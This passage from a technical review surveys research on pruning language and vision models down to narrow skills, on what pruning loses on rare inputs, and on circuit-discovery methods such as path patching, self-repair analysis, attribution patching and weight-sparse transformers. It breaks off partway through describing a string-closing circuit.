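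After 10,000 steps of this training on the first composite, the network could be pruned more heavily and still perform that composite, but performance on the second did not recover at any sparsity. The number of surviving neurons no longer measures the original network, because the extra training moved the first skill into fewer neurons and erased the second.

### Pruning, distillation and training from scratch

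Michaud and colleagues next compared pruning with training a small network from scratch, either by ordinary training on the narrow task or by distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a large "teacher".

Michaud and colleagues' first realistic task was to recognise the even handwritten digits in MNIST. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and classified 98.7% of all test digits correctly. They required each small network to reach 97%, and compared how many neurons and training examples it needed. Pruning followed by further training beat both distillation and training from scratch, whether they chose neurons by attribution score or with the group lasso. Only pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. So about 1% of the original 2,400 neurons was enough for the even digits, provided that those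 neurons were trained further. They didn't test whether the pruned networks still recognised odd digits.

For language models, the narrow task was predicting the next token in Python programs. Removing neurons from the MLP blocks of Llama-3.2-1B raised the loss quickly, even when few were removed. Training with a group-lasso penalty before pruning slowed this rise but slightly increased the loss of the unpruned model. It also allowed networks with 30%, 63% and 80% of their neurons removed to recover with more training. But pruning without the penalty and then training on Python was more efficient overall.

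Michaud and colleagues pruned between 50% and 95% of the neurons and between 50% and 90% of the residual-stream dimensions from Llama-3.2-1B, then trained the resulting networks further. They compared these pruned networks with new networks of nine sizes, some trained from scratch and some distilled from the eight-billion-weight Llama-3.1-8B. For a given size and amount of Python data, the pruned networks reached a lower loss. That amount excludes all the text Llama-3.2-1B had already learned from, which gave the pruned networks an advantage, so the result applies to someone who already has a general model.

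The choice of neurons mattered little after further training. In one comparison, Michaud and colleagues removed 50% of the neurons and 20% of the residual-stream dimensions, choosing them either by attribution score or at random. The attribution-pruned model was better at first. After 5,365 steps of further training, it matched the original model's loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301.

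They take this as evidence that Llama has no distinct set of "Python neurons", or at least none that can be found with attribution scores. The result has two other possible explanations. The attribution scores for residual-stream dimensions were nearly uncorrelated with the measured effects, so the selection of those dimensions was close to random. Further training can also make up for a poor selection, as it did when BERT's heads and blocks were chosen at random.

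Michaud and colleagues leave open whether a general model's breadth comes from many separate, task-specific mechanisms or from one unified algorithm that serves every task. If the mechanisms are separate, it should be possible to copy the few that a narrow task needs into a small network. If there is one unified algorithm, a narrow model may never be as good as a general one.

### Mathematics and code models

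Selection matters much more when no training follows. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, worked with models that Alibaba had already specialised, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, each in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. They recorded how strongly every MLP neuron fired on the target task (mathematics or code) and on "distractor" tasks (questions about a passage, and everyday conversation). A neuron's selectivity was

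S = (average on target − average on distractors) / standard deviation

Selective pruning removed the same share of neurons from every layer, choosing those with the lowest selectivity. The maths models were then tested on school word problems, and the code models on writing short Python functions that had to pass hidden tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows the results after the heaviest pruning followed by light fine-tuning on the target task.

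| Model | Full | 10% removed | 20% removed | 35% removed | 35%, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 94.5 | 92.2 | 85.7 | 57.9 | 73.8 |
| Maths, 1.5B | 84.0 | 82.1 | 68.9 | 22.4 | 51.3 |
| Code, 7B | 85.4 | 79.3 | 65.9 | 43.3 | 68.3 |
| Code, 1.5B | 62.8 | 45.1 | 32.9 | 6.7 | 31.1 |

Removing the *most* selective neurons had a far larger effect. The models came close to failure on the target task after losing about 5% of their neurons and got nothing right after losing about 10%. Their outputs on the distractor tasks stayed fairly similar to the original models' outputs, while selective pruning changed them more. The most selective neurons were therefore necessary for the target task and fairly specific to it, although similarity to the original output is a weaker test than correctness.

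This doesn't mean that 10% of the neurons do the mathematics, because a smaller group within that 10% might be enough to break the model. Some of the other 90% are also needed, since the larger maths model lost 37 points when its least selective 35% were removed. Siam and colleagues point out that selectivity measures how differently a neuron fires on mathematics and conversation, not how much it contributes to mathematics. A neuron that averages 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 on conversation can get the same selectivity score as one that averages 0.1 and 0.4, so pruning treats them alike, although the first is much more active on mathematics. Many of the removed neurons were probably used for both.

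Selective pruning also beat random pruning at every level. This can be reconciled with the Llama result because Siam and colleagues compared the methods before any fine-tuning, while the random and attribution-pruned Llama models became equal only after thousands of training steps. Both results are consistent with the skill initially depending on particular neurons but being able to move to others.

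Pruning can also damage a model's ability to end its reply. With 30% of its neurons removed, the larger maths model still answered 68.7% of the problems correctly, but 99.7% of its outputs fell into endless repetition. It often reached the right answer and then failed to produce the token that ends a reply. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) reports the same pattern in pruned DeepSeek reasoning models, on mathematics problems that the full models had solved. As sparsity rose from 50% to 60%, the share of answers that never ended grew sharply, while the share that ended with a wrong result hardly changed. Counting every unfinished answer as wrong would therefore overstate how much of the network the mathematics itself requires.

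### Pruning by language, subject and task

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, pruned general models for specific uses without further training. They describe each use by its language, subject and task, such as summarising legal documents in Korean. They use "neuron" to mean a single row or column of any weight matrix, including those in the attention heads. They measure a neuron's relevance to a document by how much the layer's output changes without that neuron.

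Their method collects three sets of documents. In the Korean example, the first contains Korean documents on all subjects and tasks, the second contains legal documents in all languages and on all tasks, and the third contains summaries in all languages and on all subjects. The method removes a neuron only if it ranks among the least relevant for every document in all three sets. This rule is cautious because it keeps neurons that a Korean legal summariser may never need, such as those that matter for Korean recipes or English contracts.

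With 25% of the parameters of Llama3-8B removed, three such models kept 92%, 83% and 94% of the original's performance on Korean legal summaries, English medical questions and Chinese product reviews. For heavier pruning, Zhao and colleagues also removed whole layers. They tested the results on three specialised benchmarks and on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions:

| Parameters removed | Specialised tests (average) | MMLU |
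|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.7 | 63.1 |
| 25% | 53.3 | 51.9 |
| 35% | 51.4 | 50.2 |
| 45% | 50.6 | 48.4 |

Some of the removed parameters also supported the specialised skills. With 45% of the parameters removed, scores fell by 9 points on the specialised tests and by 15 on MMLU. The 6-point difference is the damage specific to other subjects, and it is smaller than the 9-point loss they share. A method that dropped whole layers without regard to the intended use did far worse, scoring 10.2 on the specialised tests with 43.8% removed.

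Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models*, found that the task played an even smaller role. They removed individual weights from Qwen-3 32B using an existing method, Wanda, which scores a weight by its squared value times the average squared input it receives. Wanda normally measures these inputs on general web text. Tian and colleagues added examples from the three benchmarks they later tested on.

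| Weights removed | Average accuracy, general text only | Average accuracy, task examples added |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.3 | 68.4 |
| 75% | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| 90% | 24.8 | 25.6 |

The full model scored 72.5, and guessing on four-option questions gives 25. Taking the task into account when pruning raised the score by about one point at each level, so largely the same weights matter for exam questions and ordinary text, at least by Wanda's measure. Tian and colleagues also sorted each layer's input channels by whether they were more active on general text, more active on the task examples, or about equally active on both. The equally active channels dominated the lower layers and nearly disappeared towards the top.

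Removing half of the weights in Qwen-3 lowered its score by four points, whereas removing only a fifth of the neurons in the larger Qwen code model lowered its score by almost 20. Much of this difference may come from removing whole neurons rather than individual weights. Tian and colleagues also removed half of the weights while keeping exactly two in every block of four, a pattern that some hardware can exploit. With the same model, tests and sparsity, this restriction lowered the average score from 68.4 to 60.3. Removing whole neurons restricts the choice of which weights to remove much further.

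### What pruning loses on rare and hard inputs

In these experiments the average score often fell only slightly, but that doesn't prove that most of the removed weights did nothing, because a small average loss can hide large losses on particular inputs. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) were early to show this, in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 image-recognition networks at each of several sparsities on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Removing 90% of the weights lowered the average accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%. For 637 classes, the change in accuracy differed significantly from this overall drop, compared with about 50 expected by chance at the 5% threshold they used. A few classes improved, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

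For each test image, Hooker and colleagues also compared the most common label among the 30 pruned networks with the most common label among the 30 full ones. At 90% sparsity, the two labels differed for 10.3% of the images. These images were hard even for the full networks, which classified only about 40% of them correctly. In a study with 85 people, 44% of the sampled images in this group required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of other images. Many showed several objects, and a fifth had a wrong or inadequate label.

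Only part of the disagreement comes from lost weights. Storing the weights with fewer digits left accuracy practically unchanged but altered the most common label for 2,019 images. Some images are apparently so close to the border between two classes that any small change to the network changes their label. Pruning 90% of the weights altered the most common label for 5,136 images, so pruning had a substantial effect of its own. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the extra weights help with rare and atypical cases, and *As easy as PIE* (2025) applies their approach to language models.

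Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, made a similar argument about whole tasks. They argued that a language model's smallest weights hold knowledge it needs for difficult tasks, and likened these weights to non-coding DNA, which biologists once thought useless. The experiments varied task difficulty in several ways, such as changing the number of answer options or the number of worked examples in the prompt. With five worked examples, the model Vicuna-7B could lose the smallest 14% of its weights without getting worse on MMLU. With no examples, the same pruning lowered its score.

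Yin and colleagues also tested whether the small weights mattered for their values or only as spare capacity for later training. They fine-tuned one version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with the small weights fixed at their pre-trained values, and another with those weights deleted but allowed to grow back. The version with fixed weights did better, and on easier tasks 90% of the weights could be frozen without hurting performance. The small weights therefore held useful information that the fine-tuning data couldn't replace. Yin and colleagues call the damage from deleting them irreversible, but this depends on how much training follows. With further training, Michaud and colleagues' pruned Llama returned to its original loss on Python.

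Later work supports the claim that pruning harms some inputs much more than others, but harder tasks do not always suffer first. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026), simple and medium requests in one dataset lost more accuracy under heavy pruning than complex ones did. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance on reasoning tasks declined the most gradually, with larger models such as OPT-30B holding steady until 50–60% of the weights were removed. A weight's size is also an unreliable guide to how much removing it matters. According to *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), zeroing the largest weights in one type of MLP matrix had no measurable effect in five language models.

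*Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) measured how unevenly pruning affects different problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. After 40% of the feed-forward (MLP) part of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was pruned, the model's coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in repeated attempts, was 63.3%. Coverage would have been 92.1% if pruning had reduced the chance of success by the same factor on every problem. Some problems stayed easy, while the model went from solving others regularly to solving them rarely, which a single average would not show.

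### Abilities that the tests did not cover

Multiple-choice tests can also hide losses. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows that a pruned model may still pick the right answer from a list when it can no longer produce that answer. All three benchmarks in Tian and colleagues' averages are multiple-choice. When Zhao and colleagues removed 25% of Llama3-8B for use in particular languages, its score on multiple-choice science questions fell from 70.7 to 62.4, while its score on word problems that it had to work out in writing fell from 58.3 to 37.0. Safety behaviour can also depend on a small share of the weights, under 1% in research cited in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026), so a pruned model needs new safety tests even if its other scores have held up.

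Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) identified something that apparently redundant parts of a model had been doing. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, they searched for attention heads that GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, could lose without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Removing 729 of its 1,200 heads improved its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10.08 to 9.16.

They then gave the model the first 32 tokens of passages from its training data that it had previously continued word for word. The full model reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly for 5,540 passages, and the pruned model did so for 473. Removing 729 heads at random reduced recall further, to 330 passages on average, but it also raised perplexity to 147, so those models predicted text poorly in general. Removing the selected heads greatly reduced exact recall while leaving ordinary prediction largely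 intact.

A search based on another benchmark, which asks for the last word of a passage, selected a different and smaller set of 558 heads. Removing these also cut recall, to 1,133 passages. Exact recall therefore seems to depend on many heads across the model rather than on a single group. Losing it is welcome for some uses, since memorised passages can include private or copyrighted text. But a researcher who tested only Wikipedia prediction would have counted 61% of the heads as unnecessary.

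## Circuits in ordinary language models, from one sentence pattern to six tasks

Circuit researchers leave a model's weights unchanged and try to identify the parts it uses for one behaviour, whereas pruning a model down to one skill changes it, and further training changes it again. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) describes circuits as generally containing no more than 5% of a model and being both necessary and sufficient for their tasks. The most studied circuit illustrates that how well this description holds depends heavily on the test.

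### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers generated many such sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and items.

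They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The model gave the correct name the higher score in 99.3% of the sentences.

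To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to a chosen later part, and recorded how far the logit difference moved. This method, path patching, first identified the heads that act directly on the output, then the heads that influence those, and so on. The resulting circuit finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other:

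| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, previous token and induction heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

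The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers make the model less confident, which reduces the penalty for its mistakes during training.

The circuit's 26 heads make up 18% of the model's 144. Most matter only at certain words, so the share is 1.1% if each head at each token position is counted separately. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences that had the same template and three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance.

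Neither percentage includes the MLP blocks, which stayed in place throughout. The model still performed well after losing any single MLP block except the first, but it could not do the task with only the first one left. In each layer of GPT-2 small, the MLP block has about twice as many weights as the attention heads, so the task could need far more than 18% of the whole network.

The explanation did predict that an extra sentence repeating "Mary" would cause errors, because the circuit rejects whichever name occurs twice. With such a sentence added, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John".

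### Backup heads and self-repair

In the intact model, the three name movers contribute more directly to the right answer than any other heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the eight backup heads did the copying instead. The small drop therefore understates how much the name movers do in the intact model.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage this compensation hides. In their version of the experiment, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times the total damage from removing each head separately. Tests on single heads therefore underestimate the importance of both groups, because other heads compensate for a missing name mover and the backups contribute little while the name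 movers work.

Gong and colleagues also prove that the problem can be impossible to solve from the intact model. They construct a case in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant part have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone, so no score based on these quantities can separate them. Their method instead measures the effect of removing a candidate head u twice, once from the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads S:

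score(u) = effect of removing u after S − effect of removing u alone

The effect is the size of the change in the model's output. In GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as S, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When S was a different set of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method's figure was 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not only on how badly the model is damaged. The method still requires knowing in advance which heads to remove.

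Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test called completeness. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. The circuit is complete if, for every subset K of its parts,

| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

is small. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them is faithful, but removing that mechanism leaves the circuit with nothing while the model still works, so it fails the test. For the indirect-object circuit, random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small differences, but a step-by-step search found subsets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's performance. The 26 heads therefore leave out something that the model can fall back on. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26 heads did, so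 faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete account.

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 had learned to compensate because its training used dropout, which switches off random parts at each step. But *The Hydra Effect* reports compensation in models trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then studied it on ordinary text in several model families. They compared the change in the correct token's logit after removing a head with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

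self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda also saw the backup name movers copying names in ordinary text while the model was intact, so these heads are redundant for the indirect-object task but do similar work on other inputs.

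Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than backup. Before producing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

Removing a head may also lower a logit by less than the head added because a later part of the network was already cancelling some of its effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, although nothing has replaced the head. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the indirect-object task to two negative name movers, which counteract the name movers in this way.

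Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such counterweights are the general explanation. They varied the strength λ of an important part's signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). The contribution of a backup that switches on should stay flat at first and rise once the signal has weakened enough. A counterweight's contribution should follow a straight line,

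E(λ) = own + γλ, with γ below zero,

where "own" is what it contributes independently of that signal. Of the ten heads they could test in the indirect-object circuit, seven fitted such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

In their main experiment, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models, each with about 7 to 9 billion weights, to judge whether statements were true. One or two neurons accounted for between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 later neurons and directions that these could influence, 52 counteracted the signal and 16 reinforced it. But the researchers chose these parts because their weights were linked to words for truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both kinds of response in Pythia-410M, a small open model. As the experiment removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text,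 the backup heads' contribution grew and the suppression of copied tokens fell almost to zero.

When counting redundant parts, it matters why an ablation does little damage. The network may have a second way to do the task, but the cause may also be rescaling or the loss of a counterweight.

### How the ablation method changes the score

The 87% for the indirect-object circuit also depends on details of the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders varied these details one at a time. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating a head changes the input to every later part of the model, while ablating a connection changes the input to only one. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well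 above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position lowered them further. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

The order of the arithmetic also changes the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores. Scores for single sentences also varied widely, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

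Some of these choices have a right answer. If a circuit consists of connections, the test should ablate connections. Other choices change the task itself, as Miller and colleagues showed with a tiny transformer built from a known program. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input, so the connection seems unnecessary under resample ablation. Under zero ablation, however, the program fails. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

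Mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, so the heads in the indirect-object circuit only have to choose which name. Testing whether a circuit can also work out that a name is needed would require zero ablation.

Resampling can also add misleading information. When Pythia-2.8B had to recall whether athletes play football, baseball or basketball, mean-ablating the whole model reduced accuracy to about 33%, the same as guessing. Resample ablation reduced it to 0%, because the substituted activations always came from an athlete in a different sport.

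The circuit found also depends on the choice of sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits from different versions of the same task, such as indirect-object sentences with three people. A circuit found on one version was faithful to another in fewer than half of the pairs tested. All three models had indirect-object pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other version. A model may therefore use several mechanisms for what researchers call one task.

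### Scoring every part at once

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit largely by hand. To compare many tasks, researchers need a faster method, and most use some form of attribution patching. It takes a normal input x and an altered input x′ with a different answer, and estimates what would happen if one part's activation changed from its value on x to its value on x′:

score = (a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂L/∂a

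Here a is the part's activation and L is the log-probability of the correct answer. This is Michaud and colleagues' attribution score for pruning, applied to changing an activation instead of removing weights.

The estimate fails where the gradient is zero. Suppose L rises one-for-one with a until a reaches 1 and then stays constant. If a is 3 on the normal input and 0 on the altered one, patching lowers L by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the score is zero. A variant, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. With five points, at a = 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the score is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, close to the true change of −1.

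Relevance patching (RelP) uses the same product but calculates the gradient differently, for example by treating the attention pattern and the rescaling factor as constants. It needs only one backward pass through the network.

### Six tasks and five models

Li and Subramani used both methods on five models with 2.6 to 4 billion weights, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring K% of parts as that example's circuit Cᵢ. The task's consensus circuit S_P contains every part that appears in at least P% of these circuits. The main results use K = 10 and P = 50.

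They measured consistency by the average share of an example's circuit that the consensus circuit covers:

Reuse@P = (1/n) Σᵢ |S_P ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

For necessity, they zero-ablated the consensus circuit and, separately, its size-matched random control:

necessity = (accuracy without control − accuracy without circuit) / original accuracy

If a model scores 100% when intact, 80% without the control and 30% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5. For specificity, let Δ(A, B) be the accuracy lost on task A when task B's circuit is removed. With six tasks,

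specificity gap for A = Δ(A, A) − (1/5) Σ Δ(A, B), summed over the other five tasks B.

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | MLP neurons, EAP-IG | MLP neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Different examples of a task mostly use the same heads and MLP blocks. But with circuits found by EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowers its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. When circuits are made of neurons, this difference is much larger, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. Mean ablation gave similar results, with EAP-IG gaps of 1.6 points for heads and blocks and 36.1 points for neurons.

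The "10%" in these circuits is a share of heads and blocks, not of weights. In Llama 3.2 3B, the average EAP-IG circuit for addition contained 42 of the 672 heads and all 28 MLP blocks. The MLP blocks alone hold about two thirds of the model's weights. In Gemma 2 2B, a typical circuit had 24 parts, nearly all of them MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 such blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so even circuits for unrelated tasks would almost inevitably overlap.

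This also weakens the random control. Its parts must come from outside the circuit, so when the circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks, the control can't include any and can't be properly matched. The comparison then probably overstates how necessary the circuit is. The specificity gap doesn't have this problem, because it compares the circuits with one another.

Li and Subramani also measured overlap as the number of parts two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The Gemma models raise the average overlap between tasks, but it was still between 0.45 and 0.49 in the Llama and Qwen models.

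The two methods also differ on necessity, at 0.56 and 0.11 for heads and blocks. This may be partly because EAP-IG selects more parts from early layers, and removing an early part affects everything after it. Both methods could also be right if a task has more than one faithful circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this strong non-uniqueness when the circuits share few connections. Yavuz found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Li and Subramani removed circuits but did not run them in isolation, so their experiment can't show whether both methods found circuits that were sufficient for the task.

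### What the consensus leaves out

The consensus circuits in Gemma 2 2B contained 2,242 neurons on average, or 0.9% of the model's neurons. Removing the addition circuit eliminated the model's accuracy on addition, while removing another task's circuit typically reduced it by 26% to 31%. A very small share of the neurons can therefore be both necessary for a task and fairly specific to it. But the consensus circuits covered only 9.4% of the neurons in each example's own circuit, so they are unlikely to be sufficient for the task.

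The indirect-object task was an exception, because removing its consensus neurons left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found a likely reason when they repeated the Gemma experiment using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that represent the residual stream as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

Removing the 256 features that recurred across indirect-object sentences left accuracy at 100%. Removing each sentence's own highest-scoring features reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. The paper concludes that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. In this case, keeping only the features that the examples shared discarded the ones that did the task.

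### A common core, or parts that are too large

Unrelated tasks seem to need the same heads and MLP blocks, and one possible reason is that they really do depend on a common core. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. These are only 2.4% of the model's heads and blocks, but they contain about a third of its weights because they include half of the MLP blocks.

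The three heads had general roles. One sent 76% of its attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text, a common pattern called an attention sink. Another sent 74% to the body of the prompt, mainly to the digits in addition problems and the names in indirect-object sentences. The third divided its attention between the beginning token and the body of the prompt. Li and Subramani did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks, but suggest that such blocks store knowledge and convert tokens into a form that later layers can use for any task.

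Li and Subramani also found evidence for a common core when they ablated the shared and exclusive parts separately, using only parts that appeared in every example's circuit. Removing the parts that two tasks shared did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the parts exclusive to one task's circuit generally hurt the other tasks at least as much as that task. But removing the parts exclusive to addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

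The other possibility is that heads and MLP blocks are too large to separate the tasks. Each MLP block in Llama 3.2 3B has 8,192 neurons. If addition uses one group of them and science questions use another, the block counts as shared although the tasks have no neuron in common. The neuron results support this, since the consensus circuits for nearly every pair of tasks had almost no overlap. Only the circuits for the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark, overlapped substantially.

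But smaller parts did not give circuits that were both specific and consistent. Features are meant to separate signals that share a neuron, so they might have given such circuits if superposition were the main difficulty. In Gemma 2 2B, their specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. Mean reuse rose only from 9.4% to 17.3%, mostly because of addition. The feature circuits did match the neuron circuits' necessity and specificity with about a tenth as many parts.

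Genuine reuse is easier to recognise when the relation between tasks is known. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a model with 58 million weights to edit strings, then learned masks over its individual activations for operations such as copying, repeating and reversing. The repeating circuit also copied strings correctly 90% of the time, but the copying circuit never repeated one correctly. The reversing circuit scored 96% on its own operation and 0% on copying. These results are consistent with how the operations relate, because repeating a string includes copying it. However, some of the circuits' ability may come from the search used to learn the masks. A model trained only on string edits also does not need the general language processing that Li and Subramani's tasks share.

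The two explanations are compatible. The size of MLP blocks alone would produce much of the overlap in Li and Subramani's circuits, especially in Gemma. But removing another task's neurons hurt performance considerably, so the tasks probably share some processing too. A larger model might have room for circuits that are both stable within a task and distinct between tasks, but Li and Subramani tested no model with more than 4 billion weights. Other researchers look for better parts by training networks in which most weights are zero, or by splitting trained weights into subcomponents.

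## Networks trained or decomposed to use few parts at a time

In an ordinary transformer, one neuron can serve many tasks, so it is hard to separate the parts that a single task needs. Two groups have looked for units with narrower roles. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained new networks in which nearly every weight is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues, a team led from the company Goodfire, split the weights of an already trained network into simpler pieces.

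### Training with one weight in a thousand

After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell steadily from 100% over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

Weights set to zero still received updates, so they could become nonzero again. Suppose a matrix has four weights and keeps only the two largest in magnitude. After one step they are 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, so the last two are set to zero. If later updates bring the four to 0.9, −0.2, 0 and 0.3, the fourth weight is kept and the second is set to zero.

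With so few connections, a neuron can exchange information with only a few numbers in the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept widely. Gao and colleagues also limited activations, but much less severely, keeping only the largest quarter at each point in the network.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply it is nested. A third is to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string.

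### Searching for the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues count very small parts. A node is one neuron, one channel (a single number) inside an attention head, or one place where a block reads from or writes to a single number in the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a circuit with one neuron that reads one number and writes one number has three nodes and two edges.

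For each task, they learned a mask with one adjustable number τ per node. A node stays if its τ is above zero. Otherwise the search mean-ablates it, using its average over the training text. The search minimises

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept),

where c sets how strongly it favours small circuits. The same mask applies to every prompt and every token position. Since a yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, the search substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve.

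The final circuit is the smallest the search can find with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The procedure rescales and shifts the circuit's output logits before measuring that loss, because pruned models are often badly calibrated. Gao and colleagues write that they are unsure whether this adjustment is justified in general.

### How the network closes a string

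The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
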